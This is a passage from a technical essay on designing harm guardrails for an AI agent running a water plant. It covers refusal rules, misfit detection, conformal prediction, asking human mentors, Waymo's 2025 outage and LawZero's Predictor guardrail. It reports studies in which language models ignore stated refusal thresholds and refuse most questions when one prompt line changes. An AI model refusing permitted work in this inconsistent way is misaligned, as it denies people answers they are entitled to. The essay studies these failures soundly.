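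A veto uses the same information less well because it applies one misfit limit to both actions. Suppose $h_0$ is 0.1. The optimal rule refuses the restart, which has a harm of 0.010, when the odds of an unfamiliar log exceed 0.125. It refuses to open the drain valve, which has a harm of 0.0001, only when the odds exceed about 0.25. At odds of 0.2, the optimal rule therefore refuses the restart, with a combined score of 0.026, and allows the valve to be opened, with a combined score of 0.016. A veto with a limit of 0.25 allows the restart at those odds, because neither the harm nor the misfit exceeds its own limit. Lowering the limit to 0.125 blocks the restart but also blocks the valve.

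Designers who cannot assign numerical losses to errors can limit acceptance rates instead. Franc and colleagues consider a rule that must accept at least a set share of familiar inputs and at most a set share of unfamiliar ones. The best score is again a weighted sum of risk and likelihood ratio, and the designers no longer need to know $\pi$.

They still need $p_O$, which describes what unfamiliar inputs look like. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove that no method that learns only from familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the optimal rule for every possible pair of sources, however much data it has. The log loss behind the misfit signal $m$ depends only on the familiar source. It ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio if the unfamiliar source produces all inputs with equal probability, but a real fault tends to produce particular patterns. *Know When to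 Abstain* (2025) treats refusal as a hypothesis test and faces the same difficulty. Its best score is the likelihood ratio between inputs the classifier gets right and inputs it gets wrong, and the true ratio is unavailable in practice.

### What the experiments found

Franc and colleagues estimate the ratio from inputs recorded during deployment. Their 2024 method trains a second classifier to distinguish inputs known to be familiar from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, then converts its output into a likelihood ratio. They tested it with a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet and five collections of unfamiliar images. The figures below are percentages, and lower is better. Each is the average of two rates, the error rate on accepted familiar images and the share of unfamiliar images accepted, taken over all rates of accepting familiar images.

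| Score used for refusing | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk alone (Chow's rule) | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Likelihood ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| Both, combined by SIRC | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Both, added | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

SIRC, an earlier method from *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), transforms two scores and multiplies them. Adding the scores instead reduced the risk by at least a third compared with SIRC, and by more compared with either score alone.

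The training mixture included unfamiliar images from the same collection as the test images, which favoured the method. Plant operators rarely have examples of the next unexpected condition in advance. The advantage shrank with misfit scores that don't require such examples. The best sum that Franc and colleagues list was slightly worse than SIRC on SSB-Hard (17.4 against 17.0) and NINCO (13.4 against 13.0), but still better on the other three collections.

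Narasimhan and colleagues also tested the sum on ImageNet without any unfamiliar images in training. With one ready-made misfit score, it beat both Chow's rule and SIRC on five of eight collections. On photographs of faces, for example, the combined risk fell from 0.241 under Chow's rule to 0.145. The sum did worse than Chow's rule on the other three collections, and with a different misfit score it did worse on all eight. They attribute the weak results to the scores' failure to detect the unfamiliar images in those collections. Using a poor misfit signal can therefore be worse than using none, and a veto based on the same signal would have the same problem.

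### Guarantees for learners that can refuse

Some learning models guarantee few errors on inputs from any source, without requiring labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that gets $n$ labelled examples from a training distribution $P$ and $n$ unlabelled test inputs from any other distribution $Q$. They give the example of a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019, which had no COVID-19 scans in its training data.

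Their algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for another classifier in the same class that matches the first on all the training data but differs from it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. If it finds one, it refuses all inputs on which the two differ, and repeats the search on the rest until it finds no more.

This works because the true classifier is one of the candidates. If the trained classifier still made errors on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, the search would have found the true classifier and refused those inputs. The algorithm also never refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses new inputs from the training distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong is at most $2\varepsilon^*$, and it refuses at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from $P$,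 where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 100,000 examples, the guarantee allows errors on up to 20% of test inputs and refusals on up to 10% of familiar ones. With ten million examples, these limits fall to 2.3% and 1.2%. The guarantee sets no fixed limit on refusals under $Q$, nor should it, because refusing everything may be right if $Q$ has nothing in common with $P$.

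The method can help with the restart at 7 bar, which the misfit signal did not flag. Suppose the class includes classifiers that predict a burst at 7 bar but still fit the log, because every recorded restart happened below 4 bar. If restarts at 7 bar made up more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the proposals, the algorithm would find one of these classifiers and refuse those restarts. But a single restart at 7 bar among thousands of routine proposals could pass, because the guarantee limits only the average error.

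The guarantee assumes that the class contains the true classifier and that the correct label for each input is the same in training and testing, so it covers unfamiliar inputs but not a class that lacks the true classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also study the case where the best classifier in the class has an error rate of up to $\eta$ on both the training and test distributions. In that case, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. Ignoring constants, an unavoidable error rate of 1% can become a combined rate of 10%.

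Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's fixed cost of refusing. Their algorithm considers every classifier that agrees with the training data and chooses its refusals to minimize the worst total loss that any of them would imply for the test inputs. With a refusal cost of $C$, the expected loss per input is at most

$$C\,|P-Q| + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

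The total variation distance $|P-Q|$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same input. If it is 0.1, with $C = 0.02$, $d = 10$ and 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.0056. This is much better than the earlier guarantee, but it limits errors and refusals only in combination. If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the bound is 0.0036, and since a refusal counts for only 0.02, the algorithm could refuse 18% of familiar inputs without exceeding it. Both guarantees assume that the true classifier is in the class.

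Kalai and Kanade note that refusing whenever the remaining classifiers disagree can mean refusing everything, even if nothing has changed since training. Their algorithm avoids this by searching for one worst classifier for the whole batch. The guardrail's harm bound is more cautious because it can use a different worst hypothesis for each action. This approach is harder to justify as a way to reduce total loss, but it guards against harm from each action, which matters when a single burst can flood the plant.

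Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan's *testable learning with distribution shift* makes one decision for the whole test set. The learner runs a test on the unlabelled inputs and either refuses them all or outputs a classifier, which must have a low error rate on the test distribution. When the test inputs come from the training distribution, the learner may refuse only with small probability. In the basic version, the true classifier is again in the class. The fast algorithms also assume that the training inputs follow a known kind of distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve. For a guardrail, this would be closest to a veto on all actions, except that passing the test would guarantee a low error rate for the predictions.

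### Empty prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* does not require any hypothesis to be true. Suppose the plant has 999 past logs that engineers have labelled as normal, surge or leak, and that nobody used them to fit the model. A score measures how badly a label suits a log. For a new log, the method tries each label and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of past logs whose correct label fits at least as badly}}{1000}$$

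The set includes every label with a p-value above 0.01. If the new log and the past ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 logs is equally probable, the set contains the correct label at least 99% of the time, however bad the model is.

The set is empty when no label fits. Suppose "surge" is the best label for a new log, and only three past logs fit their own labels as badly. Its p-value is 0.004, so the method drops it and every other label. An empty set never contains the correct label, so exchangeable logs produce one at most 1% of the time. Designers could make a guardrail refuse whenever the set is empty, and they would know this limit on its false alarm rate without running simulations.

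The score must measure absolute fit, for example by the probability of the log under each label before any rescaling. Many classifiers give probabilities that have been rescaled to sum to one across the labels, and a natural score is one minus the label's probability. With three labels, the best one always has a probability of at least 1/3, and for a strange log that probability could easily be 0.95, so the set would not be empty. Rescaling hides the poor fit here, just as it left the posterior weights unchanged after the one-in-a-million pattern.

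Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for an agent whose actions change what it later observes. When the assumption fails, an empty set is still a reason for suspicion, but a nonempty set no longer comes with any guarantee.

### Comparing a veto with a graded bound

Suppose one guardrail refuses every action when the calibrated p-value is below 0.01. Another uses the catch-all formula, with a prior weight of 1%, an assumed harm $h_0$ of 0.1 and the largest Bayes factor that the p-value allows. The agent's third option, restarting two pumps at once, has a harm bound of 0.019.

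| Action | Harm bound before correction | Veto refuses below | Graded bound refuses below | $h_0$ that would put the graded cut-off at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drain valve | 0.0001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| Restart one pump | 0.010 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.006 | 0.14 |
| Restart two pumps | 0.019 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.17 | 0.03 |

The graded bound also switches abruptly from allowing an action to refusing it, but each action has its own cut-off. As the fit gets worse, the agent loses the riskiest action first and keeps the valve longest, whereas the veto removes all three at once. If the p-value moves back and forth around 0.01, the veto repeatedly stops and restarts everything the agent does.

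Such movement can come from the calculation alone. Suppose the guardrail estimates the p-value from 100 simulated logs and refuses if none of them fits as badly as the real one. If the true p-value is exactly 0.01, it refuses in 37% of runs and allows the action in the rest. A graded bound that uses the same estimate is just as noisy, but fewer actions are near their cut-offs at any one time.

A veto implicitly assumes a minimum harm for each action if all the hypotheses are wrong, and the last column gives that minimum. At $p = 0.01$, refusing the restart makes sense only if this harm is at least 0.14. For the valve, the figure is 0.27. A veto therefore implies that the mildest action has the greatest potential harm in an unknown situation, an assumption few engineers would choose if they had to write the numbers down. They might still accept the veto because they do not trust *any* ranking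 of actions by hypotheses that have just failed.

The veto is easier to audit than the graded bound. A reviewer needs the p-value and the threshold, and can judge whether one false alarm in a hundred decisions is acceptable. To check the graded bound, the reviewer also needs the harm bound, the prior weight, the Bayes factor and $h_0$. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, a company paper about a model that can defer decisions, Chandrasekaran (2026) recommends keeping thresholds outside the model and recording them, so that a reviewer can reconstruct each decision. A guardrail could do this with either rule, but even a complete record does not help much with the harder task of judging whether $h_0$ was reasonable.

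A veto is most justified when a plant has a safe fallback, a well-calibrated alarm and no past misfits from which to estimate $h_0$. If the pump can stay off for a day with little harm, the plant can refuse every action, and nobody has to defend an invented value for $h_0$. The graded bound is better when the available actions differ greatly in danger, or when refusing can itself cause harm. For example, if the plant has to relieve pressure to avoid a burst, a guardrail that blocks the valve because every sampled hypothesis fits the log poorly may cause the burst.

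The two can also work together. In the rule that Franc and colleagues derived, the likelihood ratio becomes infinite for an input that the familiar source could never produce. If $h_0$ exceeds $C$, the rule then refuses regardless of the estimated risk. A guardrail could therefore use the graded bound for moderate misfit and veto the action when the logs are nearly impossible under every hypothesis. Such a veto would block the restart in the one-in-a-million case, where the excess loss is 13.8 nats.

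### Whether language models follow a stated threshold

If the harm estimator is a language model, its designers might state the refusal threshold in the prompt and let the model apply it. Moon (2026) tested this with factual questions in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The prompt gives a threshold $t$ and a scoring rule that awards 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and $t$ for a refusal. The model should therefore answer only if its probability of being right is above $t$, which is Chow's rule with a loss of $1-t$ for refusing.

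Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, they refused an average of 24%, 20% and 19% of the questions, so a stricter threshold led to slightly fewer refusals. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" had a much larger effect than changing the threshold, raising the rates to 93%, 91% and 92%. For 40% of the questions, one version refused at some thresholds but answered at stricter ones.

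The models might have lacked enough information about their own accuracy to apply the rule, so Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or refuse. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the added line in the prompt, increasing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 raised their refusal rate by only about three percentage points.

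Training helped only partly. Moon trained one of the models to refuse correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of the questions, but after Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but it also answered 93% of the questions when Moon added the same sentence.

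These were small models answering short questions, and stronger systems may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models refused more often at higher thresholds, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than a model that refused every question.

A safer design has the model report a probability and a separate program compare it with the threshold. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its answer was true and correcting the resulting probabilities with labelled examples. The share of questions answered then fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose. At 0.5, this method clearly scored better than letting the model decide with the added line in the prompt, while at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. But the correction needs labelled examples that resemble the new questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of questions and applied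 it to a harder set at a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29% of them and scored worse than if it had refused them all.

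## Asking a human when no hypothesis fits

Refusing the action keeps the pump off but doesn't explain the strange pressure pattern. A human operator can sometimes explain it. Running MCMC for longer doesn't help, because it only gives a more accurate estimate of the posterior over the existing hypotheses.

### What an answer can add

The operator's simplest answer is a *label* for the proposed action, such as "this restart is safe". It settles that one decision but doesn't improve the hypotheses. A *demonstration* is the action the operator would take instead, such as bleeding air from the line before restarting. It helps when all the agent's proposed actions are bad. The operator might also supply a new *hypothesis*, such as that contractors fitted a valve this morning and it produces this pattern whenever it closes.

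Adding a new hypothesis has by far the largest effect. Suppose the designers give the valve hypothesis a prior of only 1% and reduce the priors of the other four accordingly. Suppose also that the valve hypothesis fits the rest of the log about as well as the others do on average, but assigns the strange pattern a probability of one in a hundred, compared with one in a million under the others. Its posterior weight is then 99%.

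None of the original four hypotheses now has enough weight to stay in the cautious set, so the harm bound is whatever the valve hypothesis predicts. If it predicts a harm of 0.001 from a restart, a single remark from an operator has cut the bound from 0.010 to 0.001. The operator also thought of the valve because of the pattern, so the 99% overstates the evidence from the good fit. A sensible rule would let a new hypothesis raise the bound at once, but lower it only after the hypothesis has predicted fresh entries.

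### Being right or saying "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined KWIK learning, a strict starting point for the theory of when to ask, for learners whose own actions affect what they see. An opponent picks the true function from a known class and then picks the inputs one by one. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within $\varepsilon$ or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the output, possibly with noise. One inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit.

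For a finite class without noise, an algorithm can achieve this by keeping every function that agrees with the answers so far, predicting when they all give the same output, and asking when they don't. Each answer eliminates at least one function, so a class of $N$ functions needs at most $N-1$ questions. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts fights and another always prevents them. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 379 observations to predict whether a fight will break out on any evening. Memorizing the outcome for each possible group of guests could take over a million observations.

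A learner that must never be wrong may have to ask many questions. Suppose a rule requires $n$ yes-or-no conditions to all hold. A learner that is allowed mistakes can learn the rule with at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner, which is allowed none, may need a number of questions that grows like $2^{n/2}$. For 40 conditions, that is 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners that may make a few mistakes in exchange for asking fewer questions. A guardrail can use this approach only where mistakes can be repaired.

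Rare harms cause a different difficulty. To learn an unknown probability to within $\varepsilon$ from yes-or-no outcomes, the KWIK algorithm for coin tosses asks

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

times. Estimating the burst probability to within 0.01, with a 5% chance of failure, would take about 18,400 restarts. If the learner could observe the probability itself, one question would be enough. An engineer who can say "about one in five at that pressure", and is right, is therefore worth thousands of recorded outcomes.

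All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true function is in the class. If it isn't, the limit on questions still holds, but the predictions need not be accurate. Li and colleagues point out that the elimination algorithm can detect this when no function is left, but that never happens with yes-or-no labels. The learner asks only when some remaining functions predict "safe" and others "unsafe", so some remain whichever label the operator gives. With four false hypotheses, the learner permanently stops asking after at most three questions. A more detailed answer, such as the pressure an engineer expects after the restart, can contradict all the remaining functions at once, so questions that allow such answers test the hypotheses better. A guardrail also needs a reason to ask when its hypotheses agree, and the misfit signal can provide one.

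Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) addressed it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by allowing the hypothesis class to approximate the environment with some error. An efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but they found that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. Their version suits a plant model that is slightly wrong, but is less helpful when even the closest hypothesis is far from the truth.

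### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be human. The agent takes the world models with the most posterior weight until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior, then looks for the plan with the best worst-case value across those models. This is close to taking the highest harm prediction over a cautious set, except that the agent maximizes reward.

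The agent decides whether to defer to its mentor by sampling one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. It defers if imitating that mentor in that world would be worth more than its own worst-case value plus a random margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

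Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program with limited time and memory could recognize from the history. Over the agent's whole lifetime,

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world. The constant $c_E$ relates it to the weight of an imaginary twin, which behaves exactly like the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, observations cannot distinguish the two, so their relative weight does not change. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or defers.

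This covers the restart at 7 bar, which the misfit signal missed. Let $E$ be "a restart above 4 bar". A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably leaves the first such restart to the mentor, and nobody has to specify $E$ in advance. But the protection ends once the mentor has performed one, because the rewards that follow refute the twin. The theorem also applies to harmless events, so the agent is just as reluctant to cause those for the first time.

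The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true world has a prior of one in a million and the twin is a thousand times less probable, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be within one hundred-billionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raised the weight of the true world to one half, $\beta$ would need to be within five millionths of 1. It would still need to be that close because of $c_E$, which mentoring cannot raise.

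The scheme also relies on two realizability assumptions, that the true world is in the agent's class of models and that the mentor's policy is in a separate class. Cohen and Hutter argue that the first is innocuous if the class contains practically every computable world, but nobody can compute the posterior over such a class. The decision to defer doesn't depend on how poorly the models fit the observations, so the one-in-a-million pattern would not by itself make the agent more likely to ask.

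### Limiting both the harm and the questions

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that has no posterior over worlds. In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. An action's payoff, which the agent never observes, is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. *Regret* is this probability for the mentor minus the same probability for the agent.

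The first result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question goes to zero, then in the worst case its regret goes to 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, where knowing the correct action in one doesn't help the agent find it in the neighbouring ones. There are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but together they make a catastrophe almost certain.

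A positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It must also satisfy *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do in this one:

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Here $\mu$ is the payoff, $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, and $L$ limits how fast the advice gets worse with distance.

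The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that contradict the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random times to get these answers. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where it recorded the mentor choosing the action it is about to take. A restart at 7 bar would trigger a question however well the hypotheses fit the log, because nothing similar is on record.

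With both assumptions, the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. The speed depends on $n$, the number of dimensions that describe an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million decisions have these sizes:

| Dimensions | Share of decisions with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

These are upper bounds, and a real system might do much better. At ten dimensions, the bound on the share of decisions where the system asks a human does not fall to one in ten until about $10^{42}$ decisions, and a plant has far more than ten sensors. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle but is not useful for planning staffing.

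The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), covers actions that change what the agent can do later. Its first example is a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying cannot tell which is which before it chooses. Much earlier theory avoids this problem by measuring an agent's performance only in the situations it has reached, so an agent that has ruined everything can still score perfectly afterwards. The sequel compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows a separate path, so ruining everything early counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

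Average regret per step and the rate of questions both go to zero under assumptions like those of the first paper, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. This answers one of the objections to Lanzani's rule, whose guarantee does not account for irreversible harm. Convergence again becomes very slow as the number of dimensions grows.

Neither paper requires a correct model of the plant. Both instead rely on assumptions about the mentor, whose policy must lie in the known class, and about the measure of similarity. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent whose mentor would burst the main may burst it too. Plaut and colleagues say that applications without a nearly always safe mentor are perhaps better avoided.

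The theory also assumes, less obviously, that the mentor's action depends only on the input that the agent also sees. If the plant's records do not include the age of pipes, an operator who remembers which ones are oldest would choose different actions for inputs that look identical to the agent. The operator's answer can still prevent a burst today, but the agent cannot safely apply it to the next pipe. The theory therefore leaves out knowledge that only the human has, which is much of the reason to ask a human when every hypothesis has failed.

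### Robots that ask when several plans remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a practical system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, it should ask which one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

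KnowNo sets a probability cut-off by conformal prediction, using 400 example scenarios with known correct options. If exactly one option passes the cut-off in a new scenario, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human, who picks an option or halts the robot. To guarantee 85% success with 99% confidence over the sampling of the 400 examples, the cut-off has to be set for a success rate of roughly 89%. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model gives to any correct step in the task.

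In reported tests in simulation and on real robots, KnowNo reached the success levels users had set with 10–24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. The language models used in these tests are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the rule works with any model that gives probabilities.

The fifth option is a catch-all. Unlike the catch-all for the water plant, it has a probability, which the language model assigns, and the examples calibrate the cut-off. If the catch-all is the right option, the human supplies the missing step. This works for the kinds of surprise that the 400 examples contain. The guarantee requires new scenarios to come from the same source as the examples, but an event that no hypothesis predicted probably comes from a different one. The guarantee also assumes that the human always answers correctly.

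### When the human shares the blind spot

Operators who have always lowered the pressure below 4 bar before a restart have no experience of restarting at 7 bar, which the log doesn't cover either. If they were trained from the same manuals that the designers used to write the hypotheses, they may approve the restart for the same reason it passed the harm bound. Asking a second operator from the same shift adds little, because if one is wrong, the other probably is too. A pipe supplier or an engineer from another plant is a better choice, even if that person knows this plant less well. Operators can also approve out of habit, without checking.

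When an agent's plan is hard to follow, asking a human to demonstrate what to do is safer than asking them to approve the plan. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into it. For example, an agent could propose twelve valve settings, each ordinary, that together trap pressure in a closed section. An operator who reads the list might approve it, but if asked what to do next, would almost certainly do something simpler. However, a demonstration takes more of the operator's time and gives up any advantage the agent's plan had.

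### When every request arrives at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of what happened to its driverless taxis, says nearly a third of the city lost electricity. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak and describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

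Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but a car would sometimes ask a human to confirm that this was the safest choice. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), citing the company's statement, reported that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests led to delayed responses. The company acknowledged that the backlog added to congestion in some cases.

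A human can quickly help a car that meets a dark traffic signal at one junction. On that Saturday, a single cause darkened signals all over the city. Requests that share a cause can overwhelm a team that looks well staffed. As an invented example, suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10 a minute. If the requests were independent, the chance of more than 40 arriving in a given minute would be below one in a trillion. But if an outage raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and a car that asks for help after an hour waits half an hour for an answer.

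Waiting can also create more work. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult when remote assistance handles each car as a separate case.

Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and sent the cars back to their depots in waves. IoT Insider wrote that the company traced the disruption to processes from its early deployment. A confirmation rule that suited a small fleet had stayed in place while the number of cars grew. Waymo then announced a software update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also covered the update.

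Having the cars ask fewer questions is a reasonable fix for dark traffic signals, where they already had a workable rule. The update would not necessarily help in another unexpected situation. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Fallen masonry and broken roads would cause another wave of requests, and the cars' own rule might be wrong in those conditions.

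The staff answered with a label for one car at a time, but the fleet needed a hypothesis that explained every dark signal, such as "The power is out across the city." A single person could have supplied it. A guardrail that serves many agents should therefore group requests by the observation that triggered them and send a human one question per group. One wrong answer would then reach every agent, but the operator could limit this by applying the answer to a few agents first.

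### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask at all depends on the losses. As before, a burst main counts as a loss of 1 and a refusal as a loss of $C = 0.02$. Let $h$ be the estimated probability of harm after any correction for misfit, and $k$ the cost of asking. Without a question, the guardrail takes the cheaper of allowing and refusing, with an expected loss of $h$ or $C$. With an operator who always knows whether this restart would burst the main, it refuses only the restarts that would, with an expected loss of $hC + k$. Asking is worthwhile if

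$$k < \min(h, C) - hC$$

The right-hand side is largest when $h$ equals $C$, where it is 0.0196. Asking about a single action is therefore never worth more than the loss from a refusal, and it is worth most when allowing and refusing the action are almost equally good.

Real operators make mistakes. If the operator catches a share $s$ of the dangerous restarts and wrongly stops a share $f$ of the safe ones, the expected loss with a question is

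$$k + h\left[sC + (1-s)\right] + (1-h)\,fC$$

In the table, $f$ is 5% and $h$ has three values for the restart: the original harm bound, and the catch-all's bounds at a p-value of 0.001 with an assumed harm of 0.1 and of 1. The last column shows the share of dangerous restarts that the operator must catch for a question to be worth asking, even if asking takes no time or effort.

| Estimated harm $h$ | Without a question | Value of a perfect answer | Operator must catch at least |
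|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | Allow | 0.0098 | 10% |
| 0.041 | Refuse | 0.0192 | 55% |
| 0.36 | Refuse | 0.0128 | 97% |

In the first row, the guardrail would have allowed the restart anyway, so even a mediocre operator adds some protection. In the other rows, the operator's approval overturns a refusal, so an operator who misses too many dangers makes the plant less safe than having no operator. The accuracy an operator needs rises with the estimated harm, while their actual accuracy probably falls as the situation becomes less familiar. When the misfit is severe, the guardrail should therefore not accept approval alone. It could keep refusing until someone offers an explanation that predicts new entries, or takes over and demonstrates a safer action.

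The loss $k$ from asking includes the loss from waiting for an answer. If leaving the pump off for a day loses 0.02, half an hour in a queue adds only about 0.0004, so $k$ stays small. For a taxi stopped in a junction, the loss from waiting half an hour may equal or exceed the loss from a refusal, and by the formula no answer would then justify asking. Designers can estimate the wait from the current backlog and stop sending questions when the wait gets too long.

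Some answers are also useful more than once. In the second row, an operator who catches 90% of the dangerous restarts saves about 0.014 per question. If the operator also explains the pattern, and the explanation holds for the next 50 restarts, the saving could be up to 50 times as large. When operators have time for only a few questions, the guardrail should first ask about the observations that affect the largest number of pending decisions, even if another action looks slightly more dangerous.

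## What happens after a refusal

If the guardrail blocks the restart, the pump stays off and the town's tanks slowly drain. Earlier calculations used a fixed loss of 0.02 for every refusal, which is reasonable when refusing is inconvenient but safe. When refusing can also cause the harm in question, the guardrail has to compare the action with the fallback, whatever the system does instead. A poor fit can distort that comparison and make the guardrail allow actions it would otherwise block.

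### Measuring harm against refusal

LawZero, the AI safety organization where Yoshua Bengio works, has proposed a guardrail that makes this comparison. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor, a neural network trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The full system does not exist yet, and *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as under way.

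The guardrail decides whether to release each of the Predictor's answers. Suppose a user asks how probable $y$ is in context $x$. The code around the Predictor first settles on an answer $q$. Publishing a forecast can change what it forecasts, so $q$ should be approximately the probability of $y$ given that the system publishes $q$. The guardrail then obtains two probabilities of a harmful event $H$, one if the system releases $q$ and one if it returns "noprediction" to this question. It converts both to log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and subtracts:

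$$\Delta\mathrm{rel} = \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \operatorname{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \operatorname{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = \text{noprediction})\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, $\widetilde{Q}$ is what the system actually releases and $c$ is the context of the deployment. The "do" marks something the system brings about, with its treatment of all other questions unchanged. If the increase is at least a positive threshold $\tau$, the guardrail returns noprediction, which can trigger a fallback. (The paper calls this threshold $\alpha$, but here $\alpha$ already belongs to the cautious set.)

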